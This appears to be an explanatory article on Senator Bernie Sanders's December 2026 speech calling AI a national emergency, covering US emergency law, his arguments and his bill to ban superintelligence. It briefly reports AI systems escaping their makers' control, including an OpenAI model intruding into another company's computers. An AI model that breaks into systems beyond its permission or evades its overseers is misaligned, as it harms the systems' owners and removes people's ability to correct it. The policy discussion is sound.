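# Bernie Sanders's declaration that AI is a "national emergency"

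## The speech of 2 December 2026 and what a national emergency is in American law

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told the United States Senate on 2 December 2026 that artificial intelligence (AI) is a national emergency. He cited researchers and company executives who warn that AI could escape human control and end human life. He called on Congress to pause work on the most advanced systems and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. The speech did not lead to a vote or change any law. In American law, a national emergency is a formal declaration by the president that activates special powers Congress has written into statutes. A senator cannot make such a declaration, and Sanders was using the phrase to say that he considers the matter urgent.

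Sanders does not belong to the Democratic Party but caucuses with it, so he counts towards its numbers in the Senate. He sought its presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020. He has a history of giving long speeches for causes that lose. In December 2010, he held the floor for more than eight and a half hours to oppose an extension of tax cuts for the wealthy, which became law a week later (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

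Sanders has been concerned with AI for more than a year. A report from his office in October 2025 warned that the technology could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. That December he endorsed a national halt to building data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, thought he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. On 25 February 2026 he told the Senate that the country was at the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history", according to the Congressional Record (2026). His focus then shifted to the danger that unchecked AI poses to humanity's existence. In April he brought American and Chinese researchers together at the Capitol for a panel of about 75 minutes on that danger, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*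 (2026). Two weeks later, in a release from his office, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he urged the two governments to let their top scientists share technical information and agree on "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour.

### What Sanders said and what he asked for

Sanders's office released the speech under the title *Prepared Remarks: Sanders Declares a National Emergency on AI*. Sanders may have departed from this text when he spoke, so quotations from it may not match what he said. Gioino quotes the central sentence from the prepared version: "in my view AI is a national emergency", one that "demands immediate and bold action from Congress". Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, also worked from the prepared remarks and published before Sanders spoke. Sanders had already used the phrase once that day, in a post on X that Mullick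 (2026) reproduces in *Bernie Sanders calls AI a national emergency, seeks development ban*.

The longest quotations appear in Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). She presents them as things Sanders said on the floor but does not say whether she took them from the text of the speech or from its delivery. In her account, he called himself "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than humans. He admitted that he is "not an expert" and that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". At least one sentence has been published in two versions. Giella has Sanders complaining that Congress is allowing "it" to be developed without basic safeguards, while Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) has "that product" instead of "it". The difference does not change the meaning, but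 it shows that not all the published quotations are verbatim.

Giella also puts the speech on a Tuesday, but the office's release is dated 2 December, which was a Wednesday, and says Sanders delivered the remarks "today". Targeted News Service carries the opening of the release.

Sanders asked Congress to pass legislation that pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence. He had in mind the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced on 3 September. According to his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the pause would last until "a federal regulator has established safety rules", and the ban would be permanent. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.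 The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and, Gioino reports, has not advanced since. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027, in the new Congress.

So the speech had no legal effect of its own. As Mullick explains, calling something a national emergency in the Senate is not a formal declaration and activates no emergency powers. A speech can put a demand on the record and draw attention to it, and by that measure Sanders did well.

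### Superintelligence, frontier AI and loss of control

Sanders and the people he quotes use a few terms that sound more precise than they are. Giella defines superintelligence as AI "with intellectual capabilities beyond those of humans", which leaves out the breadth that makes the idea alarming. A superintelligent system would outdo people at most kinds of thinking, including the kinds they would need to supervise it. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess is not superintelligent, and neither is a model just because it proves a theorem no mathematician could. The bill's legal definition is narrower than this broad sense in some ways and wider in others.

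Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in January may be ordinary by December. That makes the term awkward to use in legislation, because developers need to know in advance whether a project is covered. The bill's category of "advanced AI" therefore has a fixed threshold based on training compute, the total number of computing operations used to train a model. The category covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations.

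Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The definition doesn't require the machine to be malicious or conscious. It covers everything from a single program that its operator fails to stop for an afternoon to the permanent condition Sanders fears, in which nobody could stop the systems that matter. Much of the disagreement about his speech is over whether the smaller cases are evidence that the permanent one could happen.

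### How a president declares an emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs declarations of national emergency. Congress passed it after a special Senate committee found in 1973 that the country had been under a declared emergency continuously since March 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks. Four declarations were still in force, including ones from the Korean War and a 1970 postal strike, and together they let the president use some 470 provisions of emergency law. The Act made those powers dormant and set a procedure for new declarations.

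Under the National Emergencies Act, the president declares a national emergency by issuing a proclamation or executive order, sending it to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act does not define an emergency or set a test that the facts must meet. The president must then name the particular statutes whose powers he intends to use, either in the declaration or in a later order. This second step matters more because a declaration creates no new powers and only lets the president use those that Congress has already written into other laws for emergencies.

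The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, has catalogued more than 120 of these statutory powers. Many address particular needs of the armed forces. One lets the Pentagon start military construction projects that Congress has not approved, and another lets the armed forces call up as many as a million reservists for up to two years. Other powers let a president restrict crude oil exports or, under a 1934 provision of the Communications Act, take control of radio stations. The equivalent power over wired communications requires a war or the threat of one. None of the powers mentions AI, which is unsurprising given how old most of them are.

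In 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike while his Korean War emergency declaration was in force. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because no act of Congress had authorised the seizure and the emergency was not a substitute for one. The ruling still applies, so a president who wanted to shut down an AI laboratory would need a law that allows it.

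A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only notifying Congress and publishing a notice in the Federal Register during the ninety days before the anniversary. Presidents renew declarations freely. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and his successors renewed it for more than four decades. Several dozen emergencies are in force at any time, and most of them are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments and individuals.

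Ending an emergency against the president's will is far harder. The Act originally let the two chambers end one by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot make law that way, and two years later Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In practice, opponents of an emergency therefore need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him. A resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency became law in April 2023 only because Joe Biden, who had planned to end it the following month, agreed to sign it. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should continue, but Congress ignored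 that requirement for decades.

News reports of Sanders's speech stated that only the president can declare a national emergency. That is true under the National Emergencies Act, but some statutes refer to an emergency "declared by Congress", and Congress could pass a law granting any emergency powers the Constitution allows. A single senator can only ask for a declaration or legislation.

### What a president could do about AI companies

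Trump has given little sign of sharing Sanders's view. Giella reports that when outages hit banks and air travel in November, and some people suspected attacks by AI-assisted hackers, Trump said he was not worried. A later president might agree with Sanders, and two statutes come up most often in discussions of how much a declaration would achieve.

The first is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which underlies most American sanctions and is invoked in most emergency declarations. To use it, the president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

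This power would be formidable against a Chinese AI company. A president could forbid Americans to invest in it, sell it computing time or use its models. He could also stop American companies from giving named foreign customers access to their systems. Trump set a partial precedent in January 2021 with an order that used IEEPA to have cloud-computing providers check the identity of foreign customers. Biden's Commerce Department later proposed that these providers report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model on their machines.

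The International Emergency Economic Powers Act fits Sanders's worry badly. The danger he describes could come from a model that an American company trains in the United States with American staff, and it is hard to see how such a threat has its source abroad. A government lawyer could still try to invoke the act, because Gulf sovereign funds own stakes in several American AI companies and courts have read the statute's phrase "any interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to lift a freeze on an Illinois charity's assets, reasoning that foreigners had a beneficial interest in them. Using that reasoning to halt research at a company because a foreign fund holds a few per cent of its shares would go much further.

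IEEPA also has an exemption for "information or informational materials", which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994 to protect the exchange of ideas across borders. When Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in 2020, federal judges blocked him, partly on this ground. The government prevailed only after Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld. AI models process and produce text, images and code, so their makers would surely raise the same defence.

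The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA further on 20 February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the statute does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and relied on the power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them, and that no earlier president had read the law that way in the half century since Congress passed it. The Court did not decide whether the emergencies were real, and it left intact the powers to block and prohibit foreign transactions. A president could therefore still use IEEPA to forbid a chip sale, but not to tax one.

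The court's reasoning may matter more for AI than its holding. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, all in the majority, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic importance. The three liberal justices thought the ordinary meaning of the law's words was enough to decide the case, so the doctrine lacked a majority. But a president who tried to use the same 1977 sanctions law to stop frontier AI development would face at least three justices who expect clear authorisation from Congress, and three more who have already read that law strictly.

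The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not require a foreign threat, and the president can use its main powers without declaring a national emergency. Congress passed it to supply the Korean War. Under the Act, the president can require companies to put government contracts ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities as needed for national defence. Another section lets the government demand information from industry. Most of the Act, including these powers, expires unless Congress renews it.

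The government has turned to this law twice in dealing with AI developers, with very different aims. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used the information-gathering section to require companies to report when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations and to hand over the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In February 2026, the Pentagon disputed the limits that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set on military use. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the department threatened to invoke the Act to force the company to remove those safeguards.

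Both uses are closer than a pause would be to the Act's purpose, which is to get things made. A president could argue that the power to allocate facilities includes sending computing capacity away from a dangerous training run and towards some defence need. But the Act bars him from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds it scarce and essential to defence, and a court would notice that his real aim was to prevent production. The reporting power looks much stronger. A president could probably use it to find out what the companies were building, and could then use IEEPA to keep foreign parties away from it.

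Neither statute offers a secure legal basis for stopping an American company from training a model in the United States. Sanders's call for legislation is therefore sounder than his use of the phrase "national emergency", because a formal emergency would achieve little of what he wants, while an act of Congress could achieve all of it.

### Two formal emergencies that touch AI

Two presidents have already made declarations under the 1976 Act that bear on AI, and neither had to do with losing control of it.

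Biden declared the first on 9 August 2023, in an executive order on American investment in sensitive technologies abroad. He found that countries of concern were using advanced technology to strengthen their militaries and intelligence services, and that American money and expertise were helping them. The order covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and its annex listed only China, along with Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern. The threat easily met IEEPA's requirement of a foreign source.

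The Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They prohibit Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data consist mainly of biological sequences. They also require investors to notify the Treasury about smaller systems trained with more than 10^23 operations. Sanders's bill would also begin to apply at 10^25 operations, so American emergency regulation already uses that threshold, though to restrict investors.

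Trump's administration announced a review of the programme in February 2025 but left the rules in force. The emergency order behind them served as a stopgap until Congress wrote an outbound-investment programme into the annual defence act at the end of that year. That law gave the Treasury more than a year to issue new regulations and meant that the restrictions would no longer depend on an annual renewal notice.

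The other declaration had the opposite aim to Sanders's. On 20 January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency because, he said, the United States produced and transported too little energy for its needs. The order cited the need for reliable electricity to support technological innovation as one of its reasons. The next day, at the White House launch of Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank, Trump said he would use emergency declarations to help the companies build their power supply.

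The order told federal agencies to look for emergency procedures that would speed up permits for energy projects. In April 2025, the Interior Department responded by shortening reviews to about 14 days for projects that need an environmental assessment and about 28 days for those that need a full impact statement. These reviews can otherwise take a year or two. The order's definition of energy excluded wind and solar power. Senate Democrats forced a vote on ending the emergency in February 2025 and lost, 47 to 52. When Sanders called AI a national emergency, the government had been using a formally declared emergency for nearly two years to help build the power supply that AI companies need.

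### The climate emergency of 2019 and 2021

Sanders took a similar step on climate change in July 2019, when he and two House Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Earl Blumenauer, introduced a resolution expressing the sense of Congress that there was a climate emergency which "demands a massive-scale mobilization". It was a concurrent resolution, so it would have had no force of law even if both chambers had passed it. Neither chamber voted on it, and it expired with that Congress at the start of 2021.

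The three tried again in February 2021 with a bill, the National Climate Emergency Act. This one would have required the president to declare a national emergency over climate change under the 1976 Act and to report to Congress each year on the government's response. It also died without a vote.

Biden could have declared a climate emergency on his own authority, and campaigners and some Democratic senators pressed him to. In July 2022, after talks on a climate bill had broken down, he called climate change an emergency in a speech at a former coal plant in Massachusetts, but he signed no declaration. When an interviewer asked him about it in August 2023, he said that "practically speaking" he had declared one, though he never did so formally. Biden had the power to declare an emergency, but he used the word as Sanders now uses it about AI.

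The climate campaigners had an advantage over Sanders because they could name existing powers that a declaration would make available and that bore directly on their problem. The president could have restricted crude oil exports for a year at a time, and offshore drilling leases contain a clause that allows the government to suspend operations in a national emergency. Part of the argument for a declaration was that the government should use these powers. AI has no counterpart to the drilling lease, and Sanders's bill of 2026, unlike the one of 2021, would write the restrictions themselves into law.

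## Sanders's case for treating AI as an emergency

Sanders argues that AI should be restricted because it might kill everyone and because a few billionaires are making decisions that belong to the public. He usually gives these reasons together, but they rest on different evidence and lead to different laws, so it helps to consider them separately.

### The argument from precaution

Put at its strongest, his case for acting now has five premises and a conclusion:

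1. Experts who helped to build modern AI say that it could escape human control and kill everyone.
2. The companies developing it admit that they do not fully understand or control it.
3. They are racing to make it more powerful anyway.
4. No federal law imposes basic safeguards on that work.
5. Nobody can undo human extinction, or learn from it and do better next time.
6. Congress should therefore stop the most dangerous work first, and let it resume only once there are rules to make it safe.

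Sanders's argument depends on extinction being irreversible, though he doesn't say so explicitly. If people could recover from the disaster he fears, Congress could wait for one and then write rules, as it often has. Giella reports that Sanders said in the speech that the government would investigate a toy that injured children, and that any state would shut down a restaurant whose food made customers sick. These comparisons don't quite fit his argument, because in both cases the government steps in after somebody is hurt. Drug law is a closer match, because a company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

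The argument also depends on how reliable the experts are. Sanders is open about relying on them, and told the Senate in February that he had failed physics in college. Legislators have to rely on specialists for most technical questions, but AI specialists disagree about the risk of extinction, so quoting only the worried ones doesn't settle the question.

It is generally accepted that the companies do not fully understand their models. Engineers train a model on vast amounts of data instead of writing out its rules, and they often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. According to the Congressional Record, researchers in California told Sanders that the companies were building the plane as they flew it. This lack of understanding doesn't prove that AI is dangerous, since doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing quite how they worked. But an anaesthetic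 can't pursue a goal or break into a computer. Sanders's stronger claim is that AI is already escaping its makers' control, which he bases largely on incidents that three companies disclosed over the summer.

The best evidence that AI companies are in a race comes from their own leaders. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. If each developer will stop only when its rivals stop, none has a reason to go first, but a law that binds them all could make them stop together. This version of the argument doesn't assume that anyone is reckless or greedy. Its weakness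 is that both men's conditions included other countries, which Congress cannot bind.

In an interview for NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders complained that Congress had not passed "one significant piece of legislation" to regulate AI. This slightly overstates AI companies' freedom, because ordinary law still applies to them. In an August letter to three AI companies, Sanders (2026) called an OpenAI model's intrusion into another company's computers "a clear violation of federal law". His argument is about the lack of a federal rule that applies before harm occurs.

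Precaution alone would justify action on AI at some point, but Sanders calls it an emergency because it is advancing so quickly. In February he cited an estimate from METR, a research group that tests AI models, that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. METR reported in November that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. Congress can easily spend two years on a bill, so a legislator who takes the danger seriously has good reason to start before the evidence is complete.

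### The argument about who should decide

Sanders's other argument, about who should control AI, would apply even if AI were proven safe. In *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, he wrote that the billionaires who own the big AI companies must not be allowed to "play God", and that in a democracy all Americans must decide which uses of AI to keep and which to discard.

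If voters elected the directors of every AI company, that would go a long way towards meeting Sanders's complaint about billionaires, but a system that nobody could control would be just as dangerous as before. The case for precaution would collapse if researchers found a way to make superintelligence perfectly obedient. The democratic worry would then get worse, because the owner would control a system more capable than any government.

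Sanders sometimes mixes his concern about who will benefit from AI with his concern that it could kill everyone, in ways that don't fit. Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing down’* that at Stanford University in February, Sanders called AI and robotics "neither good nor bad" and said the question was whether a handful of billionaires or the general public would benefit. That is a sensible way to describe a technology that will make somebody rich, but an odd way to describe one that might kill everyone, including its owners.

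Sanders thinks that the pursuit of wealth and power drives the AI race, and that the industry's money explains why Congress has not stopped it. In his *Wall Street Journal* article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he put the industry's spending against regulation at more than $185 million. If he is right, the concentration of power helps to explain why the companies keep going and why the safeguards are missing, which are two premises of his argument about survival. But those premises could be true for other reasons, such as competition with China or legislative slowness, so people can accept his case for precaution without sharing his view of billionaires.

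### The other harms he names

In the speech, Sanders also said AI could harm the economy, jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. He had raised most of these concerns before, in more detail. On privacy, he often quotes Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, who predicted that constant recording would keep citizens "on their best behavior". On democracy, he worries that voters will not be able to tell real footage of a candidate from a convincing fake made with AI. On children, he cites a poll by Common Sense Media, a group that studies young people's use of technology, in which 72 per cent of American teenagers said they had used AI for companionship.

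None of these harms is a step toward extinction, and the survival argument doesn't depend on them. They also need different remedies from extinction risk. Existing models already produce deepfakes and keep lonely teenagers company, so halting work on the next generation would not reduce either problem, and a privacy law or an age limit would do more.

Sanders suggested that November's outages might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns" in finance, health care and other essential services. A society that depends on computers is more exposed to an AI system that can break into them. But the outages are poor evidence of that danger, because the Trump administration has said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks.

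Many people who find talk of extinction far-fetched worry about their jobs or electricity bills, and these lesser harms may lead them to support the same legislation as people who fear extinction. The risk for Sanders is that opponents will treat the survival claim as one more item on a long list of complaints about big technology companies.

### Where the figure of 100 million jobs came from

Sanders has put a number on only one of these harms, job losses. The estimate of nearly 100 million lost jobs comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), by the minority staff of the Senate's Health, Education, Labour and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Sanders leads the Democratic side of that committee, and the estimate is shaky because his staff got it by asking ChatGPT.

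The staff started with 15,638 tasks across 774 occupations, taken from O*NET, a federal catalogue of the tasks that make up each job. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate how far AI and machines, including robots, could automate each task within ten years. The possible ratings were that the task could not be automated, could be automated with a person involved, could be partly automated, or could be fully automated. The staff then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results to get a total of 97 million displaced workers.

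Every judgement about what machines will be able to do came from ChatGPT, though it did not simply invent the total, as some mockery of the report implied. The staff cited no test of whether GPT-4.1 can predict ten years of progress in robotics, and it is hard to imagine one. They built on a study in which researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The researchers did not treat such a saving as a lost job.

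The conversion from tasks to workers is the weakest step, and the staff's description of their method doesn't include a formula for it. They predicted that 40 per cent of registered nurses' jobs would be lost. But if machines could take over 40 per cent of nursing work, a hospital might dismiss four in ten nurses, or it might keep them all to end a staff shortage or treat more patients. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, quoted by IBTimes UK, made the general point that replacement is not the same as immediate job loss.

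The report drew two quick rebuttals from the free-market side, and neither is entirely fair. *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes restrictions on technology, accused the staff of assuming that simpler tasks are easier to automate. The staff describe no such assumption; they had GPT-4.1 rate each task. ITIF's historical argument was stronger. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. By ITIF's account, insurance underwriters topped their list, yet employment in that occupation grew by 16.4 per cent between 2013 and the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, ranked safest, fell by 8.9 per cent.

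The other rebuttal, Rinehart's (2025) *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, was written for the American Enterprise Institute. Rinehart argued that 100 million lost jobs is modest because 4 to 6 million American jobs end in a typical month, or 480 to 720 million over a decade. But most of those jobs end because people change jobs or retire, and somebody usually replaces them, whereas Sanders is worried about jobs that disappear altogether. Spread evenly over ten years, 97 million lost jobs would be about 800,000 a month, which would be a calamity in a workforce of roughly 170 million unless new jobs appeared almost as fast. Rinehart's better objection was that small changes in method had lowered earlier estimates from 47 per cent of jobs to 9 per cent.

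Studies of employment so far show much smaller effects, concentrated among the young. In February Sanders cited the paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Stanford economists used payroll records to follow workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in these jobs fell by 16 per cent relative to people of the same age in less exposed jobs. This does not mean that 16 per cent of them were dismissed. Some economists think that higher interest rates and a hiring slump in technology explain part of the gap.

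Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings found in late 2025 that the mix of occupations across the whole workforce was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. A Danish study found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours up to the end of 2024. These findings are compatible with the Stanford result, because workers in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small share of the workforce. The findings don't support a figure of 97 million, but they don't refute a forecast for 2035 either, and most of this evidence predates the models of 2026.

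The staff acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their estimate "one potential future". By February, Sanders was calling the report "well-researched" in the Senate, without repeating those caveats or mentioning ChatGPT. In his December speech, as quoted by Gioino, he no longer gave a number and spoke only of the possible loss of "many millions of jobs", which is easier to defend.

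### From jobs to survival

The October 2025 report was about work and wages. It proposed a 32-hour week without a cut in pay, a tax on robots, and a requirement that large companies give workers at least 20 per cent of their stock and let them elect at least 45 per cent of the board. In a *Guardian* article the following month, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders asked whether humans might lose control of the planet and recalled HAL, the rebellious computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But this was the last of his main questions, after those about jobs, privacy, friendship, data centres and robot soldiers.

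His Senate speech of 25 February followed a similar order. He spent most of it on billionaires and jobs, then turned to children, and only after that said he was "deeply concerned about the existential threat posed by AI". He ended by promising a bill to stop new data centres from being built.

Sanders introduced that bill on 25 March and announced it with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) combines all his concerns, citing predictions about white-collar unemployment as well as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws meeting a long set of conditions. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, share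 the companies' wealth, and ensure that new data centres create union jobs without raising anyone's electricity bill.

The bill was poorly targeted as a precaution against extinction. Even if a regulator certified every new model as safe, construction would have to wait until Congress had solved technological unemployment. Meanwhile, companies could keep training stronger models in their existing data centres. The bill makes more sense as a way to give the public bargaining power, which the argument about democracy calls for.

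In June, Sanders instead proposed giving the public a stake in AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) describes a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies, payable in shares, which would go into a public fund. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund would cover companies with annual sales above $200 million and pay every American $1,000 a year out of an expected 5 per cent dividend. These figures are consistent, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person.

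Sanders said that the public must have "the ability to slow it down", and owning half the stock would certainly give the public influence. But it would also give every voter a yearly cheque that depended on AI companies doing well. A pause would put those payments at risk, and a ban on superintelligence would rule out the technology that many investors are paying for. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and the state has not become noticeably more willing to leave its oil in the ground.

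By August, survival had taken over. On the 10th of that month Sanders wrote to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and his letter does not mention jobs at all. It opens with reports that the companies were losing control of their technology and that AI had been used to create new viruses. It then reminds each company of its own words:

- Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause the scaling of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its safety procedures.
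- Meta said in 2025 that it would stop development if a model reached a "critical risk threshold" and the company could not reduce the danger.
- OpenAI said the same year that it would halt further development if capabilities reached a "critical" level, until strong safeguards were in place.

"That moment is here," Sanders wrote. This was a strong argument, because the companies could hardly call pausing absurd when they had proposed it themselves. But their policies define "critical" by specific criteria, and Sanders didn't go through them in the letter. He cited alarming incidents and asserted that the threshold had been crossed. The companies could answer that by their own assessments it had not, and those assessments are decisive under policies that they wrote and can rewrite. Their control over both the policies and the assessments is the best reason in the letter for having a law. Sanders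 closed by warning that if the companies did not act, he and his colleagues would, and 24 days later he and Casar announced their bill.

Sanders wanted to slow AI down before he settled on his main reason for doing so, which invites some scepticism. Politics may also have played a part. Curi describes the speech as part of a "political playbook" for the 2028 elections. But in 2025 Sanders had already raised the danger of losing control of AI, when doing so was less useful to him, and the summer's incidents were a fair reason to give that danger higher priority.

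### The cost of waiting

The "rather be safe than sorry" argument assumes that waiting does little harm. Sanders accepts that AI can do good, and told reporters in June that he was not a Luddite, so even on his own view a pause would delay something valuable. ITIF came closest to making a case for speed when it attacked his jobs report, arguing that the economy "desperately needs higher productivity" and that he wanted to hold back the technology most likely to provide it. The staff report cites Goldman Sachs's forecast of 300 million jobs lost to automation worldwide, but omits the prediction in the same article's headline that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 per cent.

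A rough calculation shows how small a reduction in extinction risk could justify a pause. If a one-year pause lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand, it would save 8 million lives on average, given a world population of about 8 billion and without counting future generations. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lead to as many deaths as the pause prevented only if the AI held back would have prevented about one in eight deaths worldwide in its first year, which few optimists expect. The comparison favors Sanders even more if people can keep using existing models during the pause.

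But if a pause reduced the risk by one in a million rather than one in a thousand, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and a modest delay to a good cancer drug could outweigh that. So the size of the danger is not enough to decide whether to pause. Someone could agree with Hinton that the risk is 10 per cent or more and still oppose a pause, if they thought it would leave that risk unchanged or let a less careful developer take the lead. Sanders assumes that stopping makes people safer, but none of his five premises establishes this.

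If a pause does reduce the risk, precaution is a good reason for one, because the companies can resume if the fears prove misplaced, as Sanders admits they might. The pause in his September bill fits this argument better than the data-centre moratorium did, because it would end once a regulator had set safety rules, without waiting for Congress to settle the future of work.

The permanent ban is harder to justify on the grounds that we don't yet know how to build superintelligence safely, because that is a reason to wait only until somebody does. Sanders's own March bill quotes a statement, backed by Hinton and another pioneer, Yoshua Bengio, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. A permanent ban would give up whatever a safe superintelligence could offer for as long as the law stood, which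 is a much greater loss than a year or two of delay. It therefore needs a stronger premise, either that such a system can never be made safe or that nobody should have one even if it can.

Sanders could defend the ban's permanence on practical grounds. If the ban lifted when an official certified safety, that official would face enormous pressure from companies with trillions of dollars at stake. A later Congress could still repeal a permanent ban, so making it permanent would mostly mean that its opponents have to win a vote to end it.

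Sanders's argument that the public should decide the future of AI is a second good reason for a pause, because the public would need time and information to choose well. But the public might one day decide to build superintelligence, so the argument is also a reason to leave the final decision about a ban to voters who know more than anyone does now.

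## The bill he wants passed

Sanders and Casar released the full text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September 2026, nearly three weeks after announcing it with a short summary. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any AI system that shows one of six abilities the bill treats as steps towards it. It would also pause systems above the 10^25 threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The ban on systems with those six abilities could affect companies more than the pause, because it has no end date and may cover models that people already use.

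### What counts as superintelligence

The bill would make it illegal to build or deploy superintelligence. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligence if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it.

The sponsors narrowed the first test before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Under the introduced version, a system has to exceed human performance in most domains to meet this test.

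AI researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that roughly equals human reasoning. The ban described in the September summary would have covered AGI, but the introduced bill bans only systems that exceed human reasoning.

The bill's definition, as introduced, may already cover the best models of late 2026, depending on which humans they have to beat. If "human cognitive performance" means that of a typical adult, a prosecutor could already make a decent case, because these models write better code, know more languages and answer harder science questions than a typical adult does. If it means that of specialists in each field, the case is strong in programming and mathematics and much weaker elsewhere. Counting domains is also somewhat arbitrary, since law could be one domain or forty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the term "superintelligence"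 widely known, reserved it for an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in "virtually all" domains of interest. The bill has neither qualification, so a system could be illegal well before it met Bostrom's definition.

The second test is close to one in a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article II of the treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The bill adds disempowerment, so it would also cover a system that could leave everyone alive but powerless. In their September summary, the sponsors counted "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, a phrase broad enough to cover a well-made campaign of fake videos.

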